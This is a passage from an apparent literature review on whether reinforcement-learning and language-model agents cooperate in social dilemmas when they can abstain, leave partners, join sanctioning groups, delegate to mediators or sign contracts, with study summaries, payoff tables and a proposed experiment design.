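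Tit-for-tat alone could not have produced the result, because two tit-for-tat players who both defect at first would keep defecting. Some agents have to cooperate in the second round without having seen any cooperation. Learning all this took far longer than with visible records, and cooperation stabilised only after about a million episodes.

### What the simulations leave out

The final cooperation rates do not reflect what agents lose during the long learning period. In Leung and Turrini's simulation, each agent played about 400,000 games, mostly among defectors, before mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection. Agents that trade for real users could not accept such losses to learn from scratch. They would have to start with a strategy learned elsewhere, which might not suit the agents they meet.

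In most of these simulations, an agent that leaves has a new partner before the next game, so it never misses a round's payoff. A delay would probably deter defectors, as in the models of repeated games, but agents that left a defector would also lose payoffs while they searched. Agents also cannot stay alone. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let players refuse one another and stay alone. Most populations became almost fully cooperative. But when refusing and being alone reduced payoffs only slightly, or when players tolerated few defections, some populations ended with every player isolated, which cannot happen in a simulation that always supplies a partner.

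None of the learning agents can return under a new name. The agents in *Defection at First Sight* come closest, since every partnership starts without a history, but this makes all of them equally unknown. On a marketplace with records, only some agents would be new. If established agents trusted newcomers, a defector could keep opening new accounts, but if they didn't, honest newcomers would have to go through a trust-building phase that established agents could skip.

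The agents also have no language, so they cannot promise to cooperate, explain a defection as a mistake or warn others about a former partner. Every record they see is true, and observers remember exactly what happened. If agents relied on each other's reports instead, a defector could falsely accuse its victims, and agents that left the partners with the worst reports might leave cooperators.

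## Experiments with language-model agents that can abstain, leave or avoid punishment

The learning agents in those simulations needed thousands of games to learn to leave defectors. A language-model agent can read the rules and leave in the first round if it sees a reason to. Few experiments have tested whether such agents do this, and the most informative one lets agents choose between two groups, only one of which can punish its members.

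### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

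Agents saw their own last five rounds and the recent moves of every agent in both groups. Agents' ID numbers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular agent for earlier moves. The instructions did not give agents a goal.

An agent that stays out of the sanctioning group escapes punishment, but it gets nothing from the members' contributions because each group has its own pool. It also keeps the 20 extra tokens that members receive for rewards and punishments. The paper describes these tokens only for members, but a sample record in the appendix shows an outsider with them, and the payoffs would be impossible otherwise. Agents running on o1-mini, for example, averaged 39.8 tokens per round, but they could have averaged at most 28.8 if only members had received the extra tokens.

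If everybody in a group contributes everything, each member ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. An outsider among free-riders therefore earns 12 tokens less per round than a member of a fully cooperative sanctioning group. Outsiders would earn more than members if everyone shared one pool. For example, suppose five agents join the sanctioning group and contribute everything while two stay out and contribute nothing. If all seven shared the members' pool, each member would get about 43 tokens instead of 52, and each outsider would get about 63 instead of 40.

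Members of the sanctioning group can gain by free-riding, but a little punishment makes it unprofitable. A member gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing when the other six contribute everything. If each of the six spends one token on punishing it, the punishment takes away 18.

The rules also contain an oddity that favours the first agent to leave. Under the formula in the agents' instructions, an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes, so a lone outsider could earn 52 and would give up nothing by staying out. Once a second agent joined it, each would get back only 0.8 per token, and the dilemma would return.

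Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The last column follows from the payoff rules. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the punished agent, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

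| Model | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free-riding | Contributed 15 or more | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 92% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 77% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 53% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 83% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 24% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
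| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 44% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 0% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 11% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 66% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The contrast was clearest between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. The Llama agents joined the sanctioning group almost every time and contributed slightly more than the people in the original experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. The o1-mini agents mostly stayed out of the group and contributed little, and their contributions fell to zero over the 15 rounds.

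The paper's headline claim that reasoning models become free-riders rests on narrow evidence. Only o1-mini had a high rate of free-riding over several runs. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each, because those models were expensive. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini hardly ever free-rode.

In two models, joining the sanctioning group and contributing a lot also didn't go together. At medium reasoning, o3-mini agents always joined, but they contributed 15 tokens or more in only 11 per cent of cases and mostly settled on a middling contribution. GPT-4o-mini agents stayed out in 41 per cent of cases but never free-rode. The percentages in the table imply that at least 60 per cent of their contributions outside the sanctioning group were high, which the threat of punishment can't explain.

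### Whether the threat of punishment did anything

In the two single runs, agents free-rode about as often as they chose the group without sanctions. Out of 105 decisions in each run, the o1-preview agents chose that group 55 times and free-rode 54 times, while the o3-mini agents at high reasoning did each 31 times. The table doesn't show whether these were the same decisions, but they very likely were.

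Even so, the match has two possible explanations. The agents may have contributed because members of their group could punish them, or agents that had already decided to free-ride may have picked the group where nobody could punish them. We can't tell which is right from this experiment, because agents chose their group before choosing their contribution. Assigning agents to groups at random would separate the two explanations.

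The extra tests offer some hints, though each is a single run. In one, each punishment token took away only one token instead of three, so deterring a free-rider in a fully cooperative group would have needed 16 punishment tokens instead of 6. The Llama agents still joined every time and contributed 94 per cent of their tokens, so the force of the punishment probably wasn't what kept them contributing. They also rewarded far more than they punished, whereas the people in the original experiment mostly punished.

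When the program multiplied contributions to the public good by 2.5 instead of 1.6, o1-mini agents joined the sanctioning group in 12 per cent of cases and contributed 7 per cent of their tokens, even less than before. In another test, the instructions described a community project with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Free-riding by o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 per cent, although they chose the sanctioning group about as often as before.

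Agents had to give a reason for each choice, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons into categories. Among agents that defected more and more over time, as o1-mini did, only 7 per cent of the reasons for choosing a group mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation, while 37 per cent mentioned risk, 27 per cent a wish to keep things simple and 20 per cent free-riding. Worry about risk may well include worry about punishment, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the choices. Still, the choice of group looks less like a calculated escape from punishment than the contribution figures alone would suggest.

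Joining the sanctioning group did not guarantee a good payoff either. GPT-4o's agents earned the most because they almost never punished, even though they contributed five tokens less per round than Llama-3.3-70B's. At high reasoning, o3-mini's agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but ended with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. o1-mini's agents contributed much less than o3-mini's but earned more.

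### Newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025, and o1-mini dates from September 2024. Later results don't show the same gap between reasoning models and others. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored models from late 2025 on their conduct in 24 games, including a compulsory public goods game. In that game, GPT-5.1 scored 93 and GPT-5 pro, which reasons at greater length, scored 91. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88 and its Deep Think version 87. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87 and its reasoning-heavy Speciale version 89. These scores combine several indicators, so they are not contribution rates.

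Newer models may have a different weakness, which matters more for the option to abstain. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game where six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a risk that all players lose their remaining units. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing could then only lower their payoff.

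When Huynh and colleagues asked the models in a separate call which course had the higher payoff, several could work it out, but they still contributed about the same amount. None of the models consistently contributed nothing when their scripted partners never contributed, although this was the best response because the group could not reach its target. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced contributions at zero risk for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk.

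Neither of these studies lets agents opt out. Models of optional games assume that players abstain when doing so gives a higher payoff, but an agent that contributes out of habit might ignore the option. It would then keep cooperating with defectors that any loner would avoid. A test with cooperative partners would not reveal this problem, because the agent would look like an ideal cooperator.

### Ending a match early

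Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let agents leave a partner. Six agents in two teams of three played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one opponent at a time. The instructions gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and used the names "action a" and "action b" for the moves, so that models would not recognise the game. After any round, either player could end the match and move on to the next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds in the tournament to play every match to its full length.

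Tonini and Galke were interested in rivalry between groups, so their three conditions differ in who plays whom and in what the agents try to achieve. In the first, everyone played everyone and each agent sought the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only the other team and sought the highest team score. The third had everyone play everyone with both goals. The percentages show how often agents cooperated overall, with the rate for the first round of a match in brackets:

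| Model | Personal score | Team score, rivals only | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Agents could leave in all three conditions, so these figures can't show whether the option to leave increases cooperation. Tonini and Galke also don't report how often agents left. Qwen3 and Phi-4 have higher rates in the last column largely because 6 of the 15 matches there were between teammates, compared with none in the middle column. Cogito cooperated most and did worst on questions about the rules and its opponent's behaviour.

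Comparing the overall cooperation rate with the first-round rate gives one indirect clue about whether agents stayed with cooperators and left defectors. If they had, cooperative matches would have lasted longer and supplied more of the rounds, which should have pushed the overall rate above the first-round rate. Instead, the overall rate was lower in eight of the nine cases and equal in the ninth. Agents may have left the wrong partners, or hardly left at all. They may also have left mostly defectors while cooperation declined within each match, which would hide the effect.

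The tournament also removes the main danger of letting agents leave, which is that they can defect and move on to a new partner, because an agent soon runs out of new opponents. With five opponents, a limit of ten rounds per match and 30 rounds in total, an agent that defects once against each opponent and then leaves gets at most 25 points and has nobody left to exploit. If it instead plays six rounds with each of five opponents who also cooperate, it gets 90. In a large marketplace, an agent could keep finding new partners, and this hit-and-run defection would earn far more than it does here.

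Leaving also distorts the cooperation rate. An agent might cooperate throughout a ten-round match with one partner and defect throughout a match with another. If the second match also runs for ten rounds, the agent's cooperation rate is 50 per cent. If either agent leaves that match after two rounds, the rate is 83 per cent, although the agent's behaviour towards each partner has not changed. Researchers comparing games with and without leaving would therefore have to report what agents do at each stage of a match as well as the overall rate.

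### Cutting ties and changing teams

In several other studies, agents choose their neighbours in a network. Of these, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing cooperation with and without that option. Its agents form opinions of one another, pass on gossip and decide after each encounter whether to keep a tie to the other agent. Cooperation survived with this system but collapsed without it in all three scenarios, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reputable agents formed tight clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

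The comparison switches reputation, gossip and the choice of ties on or off together. Ren and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, and each removal lowered cooperation, in some cases to the point of collapse. This is a better test, but the components depend on one another. Agents use reputations to decide which ties to keep, so removing the choice of ties also makes reputations much less useful. The result suggests that choosing partners helps agents that know something about each other, but it doesn't show whether agents without gossip or reputations would gain anything from being able to leave.

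In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a dollar each and placed them in a network for 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a randomly chosen neighbour or add a randomly chosen stranger. In groups that ran on a single model, Mistral agents always cooperated and Llama 3 agents nearly always did, and these groups gained ties. Gemma 3 agents cooperated between 19 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on the starting network, and their groups lost ties.

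This experiment also had no control, since agents could change their ties in every version. Even with a control, the Mistral groups wouldn't show whether the option to leave matters, because their agents never met a defector to leave. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation in one type of network to its random structure, but the cost of cooperating may also explain some of the difference. Agents in that network started with 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 6.25 in the densest network. With 6.25 neighbours, cooperating costs about 31 cents a round, so an agent whose neighbours all defected would run out of money after three rounds. The rules would then force it to defect.

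Having new partners and choosing them are different things, and an experiment on people and its copy with language models give an idea of what the first does alone. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, put agents running on Llama 4 into the same networks in which 1,229 people had earlier played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other the program reshuffled them every round:

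| Players and network | Cooperation with fixed neighbours | Cooperation with reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| People, four neighbours each | 37% | 29% |
| People, 2 to 16 neighbours | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4, four neighbours each | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 4, 2 to 16 neighbours | 31% | 36% |

People cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing. The Llama 4 agents did so in only one of the two networks, though each of their figures seems to rest on very few runs. So, at least among people, leaving may lower cooperation by changing partners before the ability to choose partners can raise it.

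Agents can also be reluctant to leave even when leaving is free. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra, by placing agents in small societies with two arbitrarily named teams, where they shared out points for ten rounds. In some tests, an agent could switch teams, either for free or by giving up 3 of its 10 points. Agents did not move to a richer team on their own, even when switching was free, but with the weaker models, many moved once the richer team invited them.

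This result is surprising if one expects agents to seek the best payoff. Most of these models also favoured strangers who carried their own team's label, so a newcomer could probably have expected decent treatment from the richer team. Chen's explanation is that agents copy the behaviour they have seen in their group, where members favoured each other. But sharing points is not a social dilemma, because a point that one agent gives away is worth exactly one point to another. The teams therefore had no joint gain to protect, and the finding may not carry over to a group that produces something.

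Groups can also remove a member, or a member can remove itself. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents that share a fishery write their own laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of communities survived without anyone starving if they governed themselves, compared with 52.5 per cent if they did not. When there were too few fish for everybody, agents readily drafted laws to remove members but then often rejected those laws, and the fishery collapsed.

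Rehm also found that a single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents removed themselves from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Leaving is the cooperative act here, because one agent's departure lets the others survive. Because the effect of framing is so large, an exit rate measured under one set of instructions is weak evidence of the rate under another.

### Walking away from a negotiation

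A buyer or seller that rejects a bad deal is abstaining in the everyday sense, but studies of negotiation have mostly measured how good the deals are. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of language-model agents reached agreement in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, but they needed about three rounds, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed one or two. The agents secured about 95 per cent of the possible gain from trade, or only about 66 per cent after adjusting for the delay.

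The rational bargainers reached agreement every time, so a worthwhile deal was evidently always available and walking away would have been a mistake. The figures therefore don't show whether these agents would refuse a deal that left them worse off. A fair test would include some negotiations in which no price suits both sides.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes such cases, but it gives the explicit walk-away rule to the simulated counterpart. From the middle of the negotiation on, the counterpart may leave if the agent's current offer is worse for it than no deal. The rule makes it risky for an agent to repeat unacceptable offers, much as the option to withdraw made free-riding risky in Nosenzo and Tufano's experiment. Testing whether the rule makes agents' offers fairer would require running the same negotiations without it.

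### The missing experiment

No known study published by late 2026 has language-model agents play the same social dilemma with and without the option to abstain for a fixed payoff. No known study adds or removes only the option to leave a partner, either. Such studies may exist, but their apparent absence is odd because these experiments would be easier to run with language models than with people.

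It could start from the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Twenty agents would play in pairs, and the program would split one pair in ten after each round, so that everybody's situation is the same except for the option under test:

| Treatment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Agents must play and cannot leave | The baseline |
| A third move always pays 0.5 | Whether merely adding an option changes behaviour |
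| Abstaining pays 1.1 | The effect of a poor fallback |
| Abstaining pays 1.5 | The effect of a good fallback |
| Agents can leave for a stranger | The effect of leaving |
| The program splits pairs as often as agents left in the previous treatment | The effect of new partners without the choice |
| Agents can leave but then live alone for 1.1 per round | The effect of leaving when there is nobody new to exploit |

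The third move in the second row, which pays 0.5, checks whether the agents respond to payoffs. In any single round, defecting earns at least as much, whatever the partner does. If cooperation changes when this move is added, the cause is probably the wording of the instructions. A payoff of 3.5 for abstaining would provide the opposite check, since no other move could then earn more. An agent that still cooperated would be following a habit, as the models of Huynh and colleagues seemed to be.

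Testing whether abstention helps by shrinking groups requires a public goods game with more than two players, for example groups of five with r = 3. Agents should play it once with compulsory participation, once with the option to abstain, and once with the program removing agents at random as often as they had chosen to abstain. If random removal worked as well as abstention, smaller groups would be enough and agents would not need the option to abstain. To test whether choosing an institution matters, the program should assign some agents to the sanctioning group at random and let others choose. A further version could share the members' pool with outsiders, so that agents could free-ride by staying out.

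The main problem with the experiments on people is that nobody knows what those who opt out would otherwise have done. Language models also make it possible to solve this problem, because a researcher can save an agent's entire history and present the same decision twice, once with the option to opt out and once without it. Chen used a similar method, attaching several alternative futures to the same agent's past. Suppose agents cooperate 40 per cent of the time when they have to play. When they can abstain, those who still play cooperate 55 per cent of the time. If saved copies of those same agents cooperated 52 per cent of the time without the option, 12 points of the 15-point increase come from selection and 3 from a change in behaviour. This method measures only the immediate effect, so researchers would still need full runs to see how much a population cooperates in the long run.

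The choice of models and partners matters as much as the treatments. Chen found that GPT-6 Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and a population of such agents may never produce a defection for others to respond to. Each population should therefore include a few scripted players that always defect. The models should come from several developers and include some that reason at length. Some agents should have no stated goal and others should be told to maximise their own points, since Tewolde and colleagues saw mostly defection under that instruction. The rules should also be worded in several ways, because in Chen's experiments a plain-prose version of the same rules removed the main effect for one of the smaller models.

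Experiments should measure cooperation both as a share of all agents and as a share of those who play, the average payoff including the fallback income, and how often agents leave each kind of partner. Agents within one population influence each other, so each population counts as a single observation. If cooperation varies between populations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, reliably detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 36 populations per treatment. With the five runs that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Tonini and Galke used, only differences of around 27 points or more would be reliably detectable.

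The seven treatments in the table would then need 252 populations for each model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid $0.28 for a run with Llama-3.3-70B and $7.16 for one with GPT-4o. At those prices, and for games of similar length, all 252 would cost about $70 with Llama-3.3-70B and about $1,800 with GPT-4o.

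## Mediators and contracts that agents may decline

An agent can also stay in the game and either let a mediator play for it under a published rule or decline and play as usual. Whether this option supports cooperation depends mainly on what the mediator does when only some agents delegate.

### A mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate

Monderer and Tennenholtz set out the theory of these mediators in 2009. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and add delegating as a third move. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. The row player's payoffs are then:

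| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so delegating and defecting both yield 3 when the other player cooperates and 1 when the other player defects. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and a player who delegates has to trust the mediator but not the other player.

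If a mediator always cooperated for its clients, delegating to it would be the same as cooperating. Against a player who delegates, defecting would yield 3 and delegating 2. Against a defector, defecting would yield 1 and delegating 0. No self-interested player would therefore delegate, and defectors would exploit anyone who did.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, meaning one in which all players have the same moves and payoffs, has a mediator that achieves the highest possible total payoff. No player can gain by being the only one to refuse this mediator. They were mainly interested in a stricter requirement, that no group of players could gain by refusing together. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators that meet a requirement of this kind and choose routes for the agents that accept them.

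### Learning agents with a mediator

In these proofs the mediator's rule is fixed. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) let the mediator learn its rule while the agents learned whether to delegate to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents almost always defected without a mediator. When a mediator was available, each agent delegated about 96 per cent of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate on the agents' behalf if both delegated and to defect on behalf of the one who delegated if the other did not.

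With three agents, one agent can benefit from the mediator without delegating to it. In a public goods game with r = 2, each contribution of 1 brings every agent 2/3. If all three contribute, each has a net gain of 1. If two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3. A mediator that maximises its clients' total payoff will contribute for two clients, so the third agent does better by staying out. Voluntary agreements stop at two members for the same reason.

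The mediator can prevent this by contributing only some of the time when a client is missing. If it contributes for two clients with probability 3/4, the outsider can expect 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. This reduces the two clients' gain from 1/3 to 1/4 each, but only if the third agent refuses. Ivanov and colleagues trained a second, "constrained" mediator to make delegating at least as good as staying out. It learned to contribute for two clients with probability 0.77, close to the ideal 3/4.

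The next table compares it with the "naive" mediator, which considers only its clients' total payoff. A score of 0 means nobody contributes, and 1 means everybody does.

| Public goods game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, r = 2 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 agents, r = 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents, r = 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 3 agents, ten rounds, may decline every round | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
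| 3 agents, ten rounds, one decision for all ten | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In both larger groups, each contribution brings every agent only 0.2, so the mediator's clients gain from contributing only if at least six agents delegate. With the naive mediator, agents delegated 16 per cent of the time in groups of ten and 12 per cent in groups of 25. With the constrained mediator, they delegated more than 90 per cent of the time.

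The last two rows suggest that agents cooperate less when they can decline more often. A two-round game shows why. Mutual defection yields 0 in each round. Mutual cooperation yields −1 for one agent and 4 for the other in the first round, and 2 for each in the second. When agents could decide separately for each round, the disadvantaged agent delegated in the first round only about 1 per cent of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, it delegated 99 per cent of the time, since −1 + 2 is better than 0. Cooperating in both rounds gives the two agents a combined payoff of 7, compared with 4 if they cooperate only in the second, but the disadvantaged agent gets 1 instead of 2.

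The right to decline also protects agents from the mediator. In another game, each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, but one agent can instead sacrifice its own payoff, which leaves it with 0 and gives the other 5. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice because the total payoff of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The agent that would have been sacrificed never delegated to the mediator, and both agents ended up defecting. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice about 40 per cent. That agent could then expect about 1.2, slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection, and both agents nearly always delegated.

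### A payment that makes cooperation pay

A contract leaves the moves to the agents and changes what they earn. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other an amount t. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | t |
| **Defect** | 3 − t | 1 |

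Cooperating is better in both columns if t is larger than 1. With t = 2, cooperating yields 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting yields 1.

The contract has to require both signatures. If it bound only one player, that player would cooperate, and the other would defect and get 3. When both must sign, a player who refuses loses the other's cooperation and gets 1 instead of 2. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players' individual promises of payment do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

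### Six language models compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts alongside repeated play and reputation. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.

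In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first player invests more and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests more and the second keeps the returns, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. If the first doesn't invest more and the second doesn't share, each gets 4.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating which move the mediator would make if one agent delegated to it, if two did, and so on. All the agents then approved or rejected each proposal, and the proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. In the game, each agent could delegate to the winning mediator or choose its own move. The agents voted on contracts in the same way. Each proposed contract set a payment for every move,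 and the winning contract took effect only if all players signed it.

The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
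| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If all agents had to delegate to a mediator that cooperated for everybody, the score would be 1 by definition. The score under mediation is 0.30 lower because agents can choose a bad rule or refuse a good one.

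For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and used replicator dynamics to make those with higher payoffs more common. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, the resulting populations cooperated almost completely. This is encouraging because the same selection had the opposite effect without a mechanism. But the simulation included only those six models, and a real market might also attract agents built to exploit the rules.

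Reputation was the least effective mechanism. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff under the more detailed reputation system fell from 1.54 to 1.36 when it covered the last three rounds instead of the last two. Contracts and mediators may have worked better partly because agents didn't have to interpret their partners' past behavior.

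### Why contracts did better than mediation

A mediator can only help if its rule is sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators would have made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The success rate was about 22 per cent lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen3-30B's often failed in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

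In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent did. The Trust Game was harder, with Claude succeeding 83 per cent of the time and the other models between 50 and 67 per cent. One reason may be that it requires a larger penalty. A player who keeps the returns gains 10, so the penalty has to be above 10, whereas a penalty above 1 is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

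One sound proposal is enough if the agents recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases; the exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. All players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

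Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap between mediation and contracts to the two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. This fits the scores under mediation, where GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The gap also disappeared after selection, which favoured the stronger models.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the public goods game, though. In the other three games, the scores for mediation and contracts differ by at most 0.04. The public goods game has three players, so it is more likely to include a weaker model. If each player is equally likely to be any of the six models, at least one of the two weaker models takes part in 70 per cent of groups of three, compared with 56 per cent of pairs.

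A single refusal also does more damage under mediation. The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues allowed had to make one fixed move for each number of clients. To prevent free-riding, such a mediator must keep both clients' tokens when the third player stays out, and the group loses the entire gain from cooperation. A mediator like the one in the experiments by Ivanov and colleagues could instead contribute half the time without making it profitable to stay out. Under a signed contract, a player who defects by mistake withholds only its own contribution, and the others still have a reason to contribute.

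Contracts can produce very unequal payoffs. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude's payoff averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes. The rules don't limit payments, so a few games with very large payments could explain these results. The estimate for Claude is also very uncertain. Payments cancel out in the average across all models, so that average doesn't show these differences.

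### Whether agents would cooperate anyway

Mediators and contracts are most useful when agents would otherwise defect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found free-riding only in some reasoning models, but the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models without reasoning may have learned from text that reasoning models generated.

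The difference may be due as much to the instructions as to the models, since only Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points. Models also vary far more in other recent work. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), before any institutions were added, Claude cooperated in 100 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 99.7 per cent, Gemini in 96 per cent, DeepSeek in 64 per cent, Grok in 16 per cent and Qwen in none. Even Claude contributed only 10 of its 20 tokens on average, so there was still room for improvement. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise finds differences between providers and between generations of models.

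A score of 0.07 without a mechanism is therefore a reasonable baseline for agents told to earn as much as possible. Agents with looser instructions would probably score higher without a mechanism, so a mediator or contract would help them less.

### Contracts in longer games

In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agents proposed contract penalties and voted on them. In one example, two coconut sellers earn $20 each if both set a low price and $10 each if both set a high one. If only one sets a high price, that seller earns $30 and the other earns nothing. A GPT-4 agent proposed that any seller setting a high price should pay the other $15. A seller who broke this contract while the other kept it would then earn $15 instead of $20. Any penalty above $10 would have been enough to make sellers earn more by keeping the contract.

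In a public goods game, the agents reached full contributions in eight of ten runs. In one run, an agent rejected the contract and kept its money. Others copied it, contributions fell and the group gave up on contracts. Even a mistaken refusal can therefore do lasting damage in a repeated game.

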